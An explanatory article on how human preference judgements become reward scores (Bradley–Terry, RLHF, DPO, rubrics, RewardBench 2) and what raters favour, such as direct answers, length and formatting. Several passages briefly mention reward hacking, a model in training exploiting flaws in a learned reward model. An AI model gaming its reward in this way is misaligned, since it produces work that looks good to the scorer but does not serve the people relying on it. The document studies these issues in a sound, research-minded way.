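# What reward models and human raters favour in language model responses, and how models handle ambiguous requests

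## How does a human judgement become a reward score?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token of existing documents, so at the end of this stage it continues documents instead of answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, began with George W. Bush and went on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through later training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

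Part of that later training uses comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, a second model learns to imitate their picks, and developers then train the language model to produce the kind of response that wins. Researchers call this preference training. It should make the model's responses more correct if the winning responses tend to be correct, but it may also make them longer or more flattering if the winners tend to have those traits. It may also affect whether the model responds to an ambiguous request by guessing what the user meant or by asking.

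### From a pair to a score

Suppose a user types "How long should I boil an egg?" and a model produces two responses. Response A is an instruction to boil the egg for eleven minutes and then put it in cold water. Response B is a question about whether the user wants a soft or hard yolk. A rater, following the developer's written guidelines, picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the label recording the rater's choice make up one preference pair.

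Developers need many preference judgements. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model. The team considered three public preference datasets, which ranged from 38,459 to 112,052 examples.

The next step is to fit a reward model to the labels. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. As Lambert describes the standard design, the layer reads the model's internal representation of the last token and turns it into a single number, the score r for that prompt and response. Nobody tells the reward model which number a response deserves, since the labels contain only comparisons. The link between the two is a formula from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things from paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

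P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so a difference in scores becomes a probability. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Some values show how it behaves.

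| Gap, r(A) − r(B) | Probability that A is preferred | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

A confident wrong prediction costs far more than a confident right one saves, and this is what keeps the gaps modest when raters disagree. Say 100 people judge the egg pair and 60 pick A. Each label pulls on the gap with a force equal to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite choice. At a gap of 0.41 the 60 labels for A pull upwards with 0.4 each and the 40 labels for B pull downwards with 0.6 each. Both sides come to 24, so the gap stays put. (The exact value is the logarithm of 60/40.)

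When the labels are unanimous, the loss keeps falling however much the gap between the two responses' scores grows, which can make a reward model overconfident about its training data. Lambert says the common practice is to train for only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that this limit was less necessary than people had assumed. Eight of the eighteen best reward models in one of their comparisons had been trained for two passes.

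Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 10 to the score of every response leaves every probability the same. Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over their candidate datasets. In one dataset, chosen responses averaged 17.06 and rejected responses 12.08, while in another the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. The scores have no shared zero across datasets, so these averages don't show that the first dataset's rejected responses are better than the second's chosen ones, and the authors warn against reading them that way.

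### What developers do with the score

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, compares each score with the scores of the other responses that the model wrote for the same prompt. The advantage is that no person has to read these responses, so a fixed set of human labels can guide training on any number of them.

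It is also the danger, because the score is only an estimate of what people would pick, and a model can drift towards responses that score well for bad reasons. So developers usually subtract a penalty. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the standard objective as follows, with the average taken over prompts and the model's own responses:

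maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. It is the average, across the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. Malik and colleagues set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0.05. A response that has become 100 times likelier therefore loses 0.05 × log 100, or about 0.23 points of reward. A one-point gain in score easily outweighs this penalty.

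In best-of-n, the language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the language model, but every answer requires the computing for n responses. Developers also use scores to filter data, keeping high-scoring responses as examples for later training.

One popular method does without the reward model altogether. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution. The ideal model takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives

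r(x, y) = β × log(trained probability of y / starting probability of y) + a term that depends only on the prompt

When the Bradley–Terry formula compares two responses to the same prompt, the last term cancels. This leaves a loss that uses the language model's own probabilities as the score, so developers can train on the preference pairs directly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as capturing equivalent preference relationships without the reward model as an intermediary.

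The practical difference is that standard DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, often written by other models, while RLHF scores whatever the model currently produces. Chang and colleagues chose RLHF for that reason. In a comparison by Malik and colleagues on similar data, the starting model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, a DPO version averaged 60.3, and the best reinforcement learning run scored somewhat higher. They tested only one small model, so the result is weak evidence for ranking the methods in general.

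A third way to turn preferences into a signal is to use an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models, which take one response and return a number, from judges, which take two and return a choice. To compare models, researchers combine these choices into win rates. Judges can also grade single responses, and developers increasingly use them as the reward in training.

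### What a single number leaves out

Some of the 60 raters who picked response A may have liked getting a complete answer, while others may just dislike being asked a question when they wanted a number. The label is identical in both cases, so a reward model has to infer the reason from whatever else the winning responses have in common. Christian and colleagues point out that preference data often combine several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, in one choice. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, raise the more basic worry that costs, rewards and preferences are different kinds of thing. A preference is one person's comparison at one moment, and it takes some assumptions to turn that into a reward, which is a quantity for an algorithm to maximise.

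The labels also leave much of a reward model's scoring undetermined. Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as a one-word reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. One-word replies are very unlike what these models normally score, but the result suggests that similar training does not produce interchangeable measures of what people like.

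Converting judgements into a score also loses information about disagreement. A gap of 0.41 could come from a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent but leans slightly towards A, or from one in which 60% strongly prefer A and 40% prefer B just as strongly. Those two populations call for different behaviour from a model. Many procedures discard even the 60:40 split. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, collected three human judgements per pair to check their models against and kept only the majority, so a vote of two to one counted the same as three to nil.

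The egg raters also saw only the next reply, not the rest of the conversation. A user who wanted a soft yolk finds out eleven minutes later that response A was the wrong one, but by then the label is already in the dataset. Mathematically, a reward model can score a longer dialogue as easily as a single reply, if somebody collects labels for longer dialogues.

### Testing a reward model

The basic test of a reward model is to hold back some preference pairs from training and count how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%. The first public benchmark of this kind, *RewardBench* (2024), consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected response each, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Later that year, Frick and colleagues reported in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores had become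 associated with worse results after RLHF.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished ones from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Those five are factuality, precise instruction following ("Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, and focus (staying on topic). The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and give similar scores to right answers such as red and green. The benchmark mostly tests reward models against verified answers, so it measures whether they recognise quality but gives little evidence of whether they match the taste of ordinary raters.

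An 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork got the top score in the paper, 84.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model used as an LLM judge, scored 79.5. The judge did better than the Skywork model on mathematics (89.8 against 77.6) but worse on focus (80.5 against 98.4). These models are from 2025, and the general ones have improved a great deal since.

A reward model's benchmark score predicts its results well in best-of-n sampling, but much less well in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses on a range of tasks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and task performance. They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, and those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good language models. Some top-scoring reward models produced poor language models because they were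 built from a different base model than the one being trained, or had learned from a different set of prompts. High accuracy therefore seems necessary for good training, but not sufficient.

### Reward models beside checkable rewards and rubrics

In early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, training a model after pretraining mostly meant RLHF. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book describes RLHF as one part of that training among several. The main addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores a response by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running tests on code. The program gives the same response the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a learned reward model is an approximation whose flaws the model in training can exploit, and recommends making tasks checkable wherever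 possible. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in Mellum 2's reinforcement learning had a programmatic check, so its developers never had to train a reward model whose noise might outweigh the signal.

That option doesn't work for many requests. Even in mathematics, a proof can be right in many ways, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, and no program can check whether a letter of condolence is good. For such requests, many developers now use rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a given prompt, and an LLM judge scores the response on each. In Shan and Shao's notation, the reward is a weighted sum, Σ w_k × s(c_k, x, y), where s is the score on criterion c_k and w_k is its weight.

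A rubric for the egg question might give three points for a correct time, two for covering both kinds of yolk and one for brevity. Response A would get four out of six, three for the time and one for brevity. The main advantage of a rubric over a bare score is that readers can see this breakdown. Response B would get only one point unless the rubric included a criterion for asking a clarifying question. The reward is also only as good as the judge applying the rubric, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this dependence as the trade-off for extending the method beyond checkable tasks.

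Recipes published in 2026 differ in how far they replace the classic reward model with rubrics. The Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped the classic model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rubric-guided data and a "generative reward model", which is the language model itself, trained to judge as well as to answer, with only a small set of human annotations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) keeps part of the classic approach. Its developers used automatic verifiers for logic, code and science. For tasks without a verifier, they used a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference, and they trained it on preference pairs with nearly the same loss as the one above.

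Rufus-Air kept a Bradley–Terry reward model in the last of its eight training stages. Chang and colleagues put it there because its score is the easiest reward to game, and a late stage gives the model less time to learn how. They used Skywork's Qwen3-based 8B reward model and found that it could not reliably judge prompts with complicated constraints, which is consistent with its RewardBench 2 scores of 50.0 on precise instruction following and 94.0 on safety. They therefore restricted the stage to simpler conversational prompts. The trained model's win rate rose from 38.6% to 53.0% on a set of creative writing prompts and from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard open-ended prompts, while the other benchmarks they monitored during the stage changed by at most 1.3 points. An LLM judge chose the winner in each of those comparisons, so the gains show only that another model preferred the responses more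 often.

The developers described above are those who publish their methods. Chang and colleagues complain that most accounts of post-training leave out details another team would need, so it is hard to know how developers of the largest commercial models balance human comparisons, rubrics and checkable rewards.

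## What are raters asked to judge, and how consistent are they?

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They asked raters to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful response followed the user's intention and helped with the task, a truthful one was accurate and didn't mislead, and a harmless one caused no physical, psychological or social harm. These aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. The team told raters to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

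The same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mostly let crowdworkers apply their own sense of the two words. But people mean different things by them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Those two raters can give opposite labels to the same pair without either making a mistake.

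### The HelpSteer criteria

Since 2022, the developers of major models have almost stopped reporting who their raters are or how they train them, according to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025). Nvidia is an exception, having released over 40,000 preference pairs together with the guidelines that more than 6,400 raters worked from (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). Under these guidelines, raters first score each response from 1 to 5 on five attributes.

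| Attribute | What the rater judges | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Factual accuracy, and whether the response covers everything the prompt asked for | All wrong, or no attempt at the task | Accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Whether the response is consistent, easy to follow and free of irrelevant or repeated material | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear |
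| Complexity | Vocabulary and sentence structure | A young child could understand it | Only an expert could understand it |
| Verbosity | Length, relative to what the prompt calls for | As short as possible | Particularly long or detailed |
| Helpfulness | Overall quality, taking the other four into account | Not useful at all | Completely in the spirit of the request |

Raters are not asked to judge harmlessness. They flag and skip any prompt that requests unsafe content, even if the user wants bomb ingredients for a scene in a novel. They also skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice. A reward model trained only on these labels therefore has almost no data on harmful requests, although raters do count an "unwarranted refusal" as a failure of correctness.

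After scoring, raters say which response is better and by how much. They consider helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. Within correctness, following the instructions outranks factual accuracy, and the seriousness of an error matters more than the number of errors. In one example from the guidelines, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. A response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names England but gets the date and city right.

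Under the guidelines, length and complexity should normally have no direct effect on the choice, and raters should slightly prefer the shorter response in a tie. If raters still favour long responses, they may be following the rule that relevant extra explanation is a good thing. The guidelines do favour responses that are easier to read because of suitable lists or tables. For an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) ranked formatting above clarity. Reward models' preference for lists may therefore come partly from the instructions given to raters.

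Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, either a direct answer or a clarifying question can be an acceptable reply to an ambiguous request. Raters should generally prefer a response that addresses the ambiguity, and they may assume that the conversation will continue, because a clarifying question is sometimes the best reply. But they shouldn't mark a response down for overlooking an ambiguity if it follows a natural reading of the prompt. A response that makes no attempt at the task "for no good reason" gets the lowest correctness score. A rater could defend either reply to the boiled egg question, because eleven minutes is a natural answer to the question as typed and asking about the yolk addresses the ambiguity.

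### What raters say decided their choice

Raters for HelpSteer3 also wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words for each choice. Wang and colleagues searched these for keywords that an earlier analysis had picked from the 500 most common words in such justifications. They counted a justification as touching on correctness if it contained "accurate" or "missing", for example. By this method, 49.4% of justifications touched on correctness, 49.5% on coherence and 31.2% on verbosity. For science and engineering prompts, 62.4% touched on correctness.

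These figures are rough. The correctness list has 21 words and the helpfulness list only six, so helpfulness is bound to look less important. "Information" counts towards correctness, even in a sentence like "Response 2 has more information", which could equally be about length. The verbosity list includes both "concise" and "comprehensive", so the 31.2% covers people who wanted less text and people who wanted more. Longer justifications also contain more keywords of every kind.

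The earlier HelpSteer2 data provide a check on the method, because Wang and colleagues also had a language model identify which attributes each justification discussed.

| Attribute | HelpSteer3, keywords | HelpSteer2, keywords (later paper) | HelpSteer2, keywords (original paper) | HelpSteer2, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 16.5% | 39.2% | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 49.4% | 67.7% | 12.9% | 61.4% |
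| Coherence | 49.5% | 66.5% | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 31.2% | 46.5% | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 9.2% | 17.1% | 0.6% | 8.0% |

The two keyword counts for HelpSteer2 use the same word lists on the same dataset, but one has five times as many mentions of correctness as the other, so their counting rules must differ. The language model counted only half as many justifications mentioning coherence as mentioning correctness, whereas the later keyword counts are about equal for the two. In all four columns, correctness is mentioned more often than verbosity, and complexity is hardly mentioned at all.

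The language model also looked for 24 other factors. It found stylistic ones, such as friendliness or an authoritative tone, in 5.9% of justifications, and agreement with the user's views or style in 1.4%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines kept raters focused on substance. They may be right, but a rater who liked a confident tone might not notice its influence, or might leave it out because it seemed a poor reason. The next section covers a sounder method, which is to infer what raters favour from the choices they make.

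### How often raters agree

The HelpSteer papers report agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. HelpSteer3 has a high kappa of 0.890, but this describes the data after cleaning. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues also report the kappa before cleaning, 0.489.

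Raters for these datasets choose from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Three to five people usually label each pair. The developers keep the three labels closest to one another and discard the pair if those are more than two points apart. In HelpSteer2, this removed 10% of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. The developers then average the three labels and round to a whole number. The rounded average was zero in 22% of cases, and excluding those pairs as well raised kappa to 0.878.

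This procedure can hide disagreement among raters, and its effect depends on how many raters there are. Suppose five raters judge the egg pair, three slightly preferring the answer and two slightly preferring the question. The three closest labels are the three for the answer, so the pair enters the training data as if everyone had agreed. If only three raters judge it and they split two to one, the average is a third of a point, which rounds to zero, and the pair is dropped from training. If clarifying questions tend to divide raters, few pairs in the reward model's training data will reflect this.

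Crowdworkers with less training seem to agree less often. Bai and colleagues reported 63% agreement for Anthropic's data, compared with 50% expected by chance. At least two patterns could produce this figure. If raters split about 75 to 25 on every pair of responses, two randomly chosen raters would agree 63% of the time (0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 0.63). The same would happen if all raters agreed on 26% of pairs and guessed on the rest. Most of the labels would then be worthless, whereas a 75 to 25 split reflects a real majority view on every pair.

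### Scoring responses and comparing them

Another check is whether people who score two responses separately rank them in the same order as people who compare them directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for the same responses, allowing ties in both. For 500 pairs judged by people, the two methods gave different results 58% of the time. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, they differed 59.4% of the time.

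The conflict rate is high partly because a tie by one method and a winner by the other counts as a conflict. With three possible results, random answers would conflict 67% of the time, so the two methods agreed somewhat more often than chance. The conflicts tended to involve responses that people saw as close in quality. All the responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and the results may differ for current models.

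Even so, the differences were partly systematic. In some cases people gave a higher score to the response with more content, but chose the more accurate one in a side-by-side comparison. The judging method also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each for best-of-n sampling. When people compared the results directly, the comparison-trained version beat the original model by 11.2 points, and the score-trained version beat it by 5.3. When people scored responses one at a time, the margins were 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which training method is better, depending on how people judge the responses.

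HelpSteer2 shows much closer agreement between scores and comparisons. The same raters scored both responses and then compared them, and the difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. Part of this agreement comes from the procedure, because a rater who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. Still, the combined preference labels favoured one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, which is a good reason to collect comparisons even when scores are available.

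### What raters read before choosing

Raters may also disagree because they read different parts of the responses. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them, and recorded every movement. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

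People rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more towards the end. They skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. This suggests that many people decide partway through, and that a mistake or a useful question at the end of a long response may have little effect on the label. The blurred text may exaggerate the effect, because some participants complained that it slowed them down.

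In about half of the trials, people reread something, most often the response they ended up choosing. Raters who reread were more likely to agree with other raters, but those who went back and forth between the two responses were less likely to. Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, probably because some pairs are hard to decide, since carelessness is unlikely to slow people down. How much of the text people read made no significant difference to agreement.

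Careful reading doesn't guarantee a sensible choice. One prompt in the dataset was a request for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One response tentatively suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other digressed into using mayonnaise as a weapon. A rater spent a long time on the words about the weapon, then chose that response.

### Error or legitimate disagreement?

The Bradley–Terry model can handle random mistakes because they average out over many labels. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that much of the variation in labels isn't random error. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot responses, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100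 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request with nearly the same meaning.

It is hard to tell from the paper how common this inconsistency is. For PRISM, the authors compared the scores that the same person gave to similar exchanges and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. The rate is 19.9% in the main text and 54.9% in an appendix, with the same similarity threshold but very different numbers of pairs. For PluriHarms, the rate is 35.7%, from only seven pairs of prompts.

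Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The result comes from PluriHarms, so the labels apply to prompts rather than to comparisons between two responses. To measure inconsistency, they compared the variance of each rater's scores for prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with that of the same rater's scores for randomly chosen prompts. They split the raters at the median, then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, using only the more consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. The appendix that reports these counts includes no calculation linking them to the 18.6% figure.

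The design supports a weaker conclusion than the headline suggests. The authors describe the filter as removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", but it removes half of all annotators. The consistency measure is also questionable, because prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who gives a low score to a question about avoiding self-injury and a high score to a request for methods will look less consistent than one who rates both as dangerous.

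The more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. This undermines the assumption that rating errors cancel out, and it means a developer who keeps only the more consistent raters is also choosing a stricter standard of harm. The paper does not establish whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

Xu and colleagues defend the opposite approach to disagreement. They distinguish errors, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button, from variation that arises because a task is ambiguous or people's values differ. They cite a study of HelpSteer2 and another preference dataset, MultiPref, which found disagreement in over 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. They argue that the remaining disagreement is information about what people want, and that developers should preserve it for its own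 sake. They recommend releasing every rater's label and recruiting raters who represent the population that will use the model. When a system must settle on one answer, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue a single ruling but record dissenting opinions.

The two positions are largely compatible because they are mostly about different things. Someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 is being inconsistent, not expressing a minority view. But if two people disagree about whether a model should ask before answering, and each would say the same next week, averaging their labels hides a real difference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ordinary comparisons, where one response is clearly better, reflect stable preferences. Their doubts are mainly about value judgements and unfamiliar questions.

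A developer has to show some raters the same item twice to tell the two situations apart. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. Widely used preference datasets seldom include such repeats, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that they don't reliably record which rater gave which label. For most existing data, nobody can check whether a 60:40 split came from two groups with stable, opposing preferences or from people who would have answered differently the next day.

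## Which attributes predict the response people choose?

People's stated priorities for a chatbot are a poor guide to the responses they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with the scores they later gave to 29,347 responses. Across seven attributes, people who rated an attribute as more important did not, on average, give more credit for the text features the researchers had designed to capture it. They did favour models that other participants saw as strong on that attribute, so their stated priorities reflected some of their preferences. The best predictor of a response's score was its length, which the survey hadn't asked about.

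Researchers can instead start from the choices and look for what the winning responses have in common. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven existing preference datasets. Prolific, which recruits paid participants for online studies, did it for its own dataset, HUMAINE.

### Finding attributes that nobody listed in advance

Many earlier studies began with a list of attributes, such as politeness or humour, and tested each one, so they couldn't find an attribute that nobody had thought to list. Movva and colleagues instead used software to propose the attributes, in three steps.

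They began by turning each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracting response B's numbers from response A's. For the egg pair, the subject of eggs would largely cancel out, leaving the difference between an instruction and a question. People can't interpret 1,536 differences directly, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to re-express each list of differences as 32 numbers, called features. Only about four features are non-zero for a typical pair. A positive value means response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B has more.

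To find out what each feature stood for, the researchers had a language model read five pairs with high values on that feature and describe how the two responses differed, for example "uses emojis". A second model then read 300 other pairs and judged which response fitted the description better. The researchers kept the description only if these judgements correlated with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of a dataset's 32 features had a description that passed this test.

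Finally, they estimated how well each feature predicts the human choice, using this formula:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × z + γ × d)

Here z is the feature's value, d is the difference in word count, and σ is the squeezing function from the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting the formula to the labels gives α, β and γ. A large β means that the feature predicts winning even when the two responses are equally long.

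Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which is easy to misread. A change of +19 points means that response A wins 19 percentage points more often when it has more of the feature than when B does. Because they shuffled the order of the responses, the response with more of the feature wins roughly 59.5% of the time, not 69%, and the other wins 40.5%.

The researchers also trained an ordinary reward model on each dataset to see how much these features capture. They measured both by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Averaged over five datasets, the features reached 0.672 and the reward models 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, but the figure was 93% for LMArena and only 30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The win-rate changes for HH-RLHF therefore describe a small part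 of what a reward model can learn from it. Part of the reason may be that the features leave out the prompt. Adding information about how the prompt and response relate improved predictions on HH-RLHF more than on most other datasets.

Some of the attributes also match the reasons raters give. Part of the Community Alignment dataset includes raters' explanations of their choices, which the method never uses. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, an LLM judge found that the explanation mentioned at least one feature active for that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

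### What wins in most datasets

The table shows the features with the largest positive and largest negative win-rate changes in each of the five main datasets. It leaves out features that are mainly about refusals or harmful requests, on which the datasets disagree sharply.

| Dataset | Where the choices come from | Most favoured | Most disfavoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to a public website, who vote between two anonymous models | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Cautious, noncommittal framing (−21) |
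| Community Alignment | Raters comparing four responses from one model | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection instead of an answer (−14) |
| PRISM | Participants scoring responses from 21 models | Informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
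| Reddit | Upvotes on comments written by people | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief reply without substance (−12) |

Movva and colleagues identify two preferences that recur across datasets, one for direct answers that stay on topic and one for structured formatting over paragraphs. The table supports the first well, since some version of "answers the question" appears in nearly every row. Formatting has a large effect in LMArena and Community Alignment, but the evidence elsewhere is weaker. In PRISM, a feature for answering without lists had a change of +5, whereas Chen and colleagues found that lists and headings were associated with slightly higher scores in the same dataset after adjusting for which model wrote the response.

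Correctness is missing from the table because Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. They did this partly because correctness might dominate people's choices on such prompts and partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent it. Their results show what people favour when there is no single right answer.

The features may also be correlated. For example, a response written in prose may contain fewer concrete suggestions, and the formula tests one feature at a time, so it can't separate their effects. The researchers put each dataset's ten strongest features into a single regression, and 47 of the 50 still predicted choices. Most of them are therefore not just duplicates, but their win-rate changes can't be added together. The changes also don't show how reformatting a losing response would affect its chances. Movva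 and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a reward model can learn an attribute that merely accompanies the real reason for a choice.

### Preferences that reverse

Because a feature learned from one dataset may not exist in another, Movva and colleagues wrote a common list of attributes to compare datasets. For 10,000 pairs per dataset, an LLM judge marked which response showed more of each attribute. Several preferences differed in direction between datasets. Responses with more flippant jokes tended to win on Reddit and LMArena but lose in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any attribute on the list. Reddit users favoured a critical stance that emphasised harms, while Community Alignment raters disfavoured it.

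*Feedback Forensics* (2025), which describes a different tool for analysing preference data, reports a similar result for politeness. Raters in PRISM and MultiPref favoured the more polite response, but voters in arena data did not appear to.

The settings explain some of this difference. Reddit users upvote comments that other people wrote for a forum, and they may have come for the jokes. PRISM participants were often discussing abortion or religion with a chatbot. A preference for humour that a developer finds in one dataset therefore doesn't apply everywhere.

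Developers still often pool such datasets. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes one widely shared mixture of about 796,000 examples, including around 115,000 from HH-RLHF and 93,000 from Reddit. If a joke beats a serious answer 60% of the time in one source and loses 60% of the time in another of equal size, a reward model that ignores context will learn to score the two equally. A reward model that can recognise a Reddit post from its wording might instead learn to score jokes higher only on Reddit posts, which would be a better result. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect a model in unexpected ways, but they didn't train models on mixtures to see which happens.

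A mixture may also combine human and machine preferences. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that language models of roughly GPT-4's class labelled the Tülu 3 data, one of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed. The preferences in that dataset, including one of +27 points for coherent, structured responses, therefore come from language models.

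### What a dataset can measure

If both responses to every prompt are polite, collecting more labels won't show whether people value politeness. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish between a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired responses differ, and its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which response people choose. The first two steps of their method don't use labels, so a developer can check which preferences a dataset can measure before paying people to label it.

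The attributes that predict people's choices depend heavily on where the responses come from, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. Both instructed participants to start a conversation about values. PRISM used responses from 21 models, which differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the subject. Community Alignment used one model, prompted to write four responses with diverse values, and these differ mainly in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. We can therefore learn much more from PRISM's labels about whether people want a chatbot to discuss abortion than about whether they want a cheap hotel.

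PRISM also provides little evidence about formatting. According to Feedback Forensics, the two responses differ in structured formatting in only 20% of PRISM pairs, compared with 71% of pairs from arena data.

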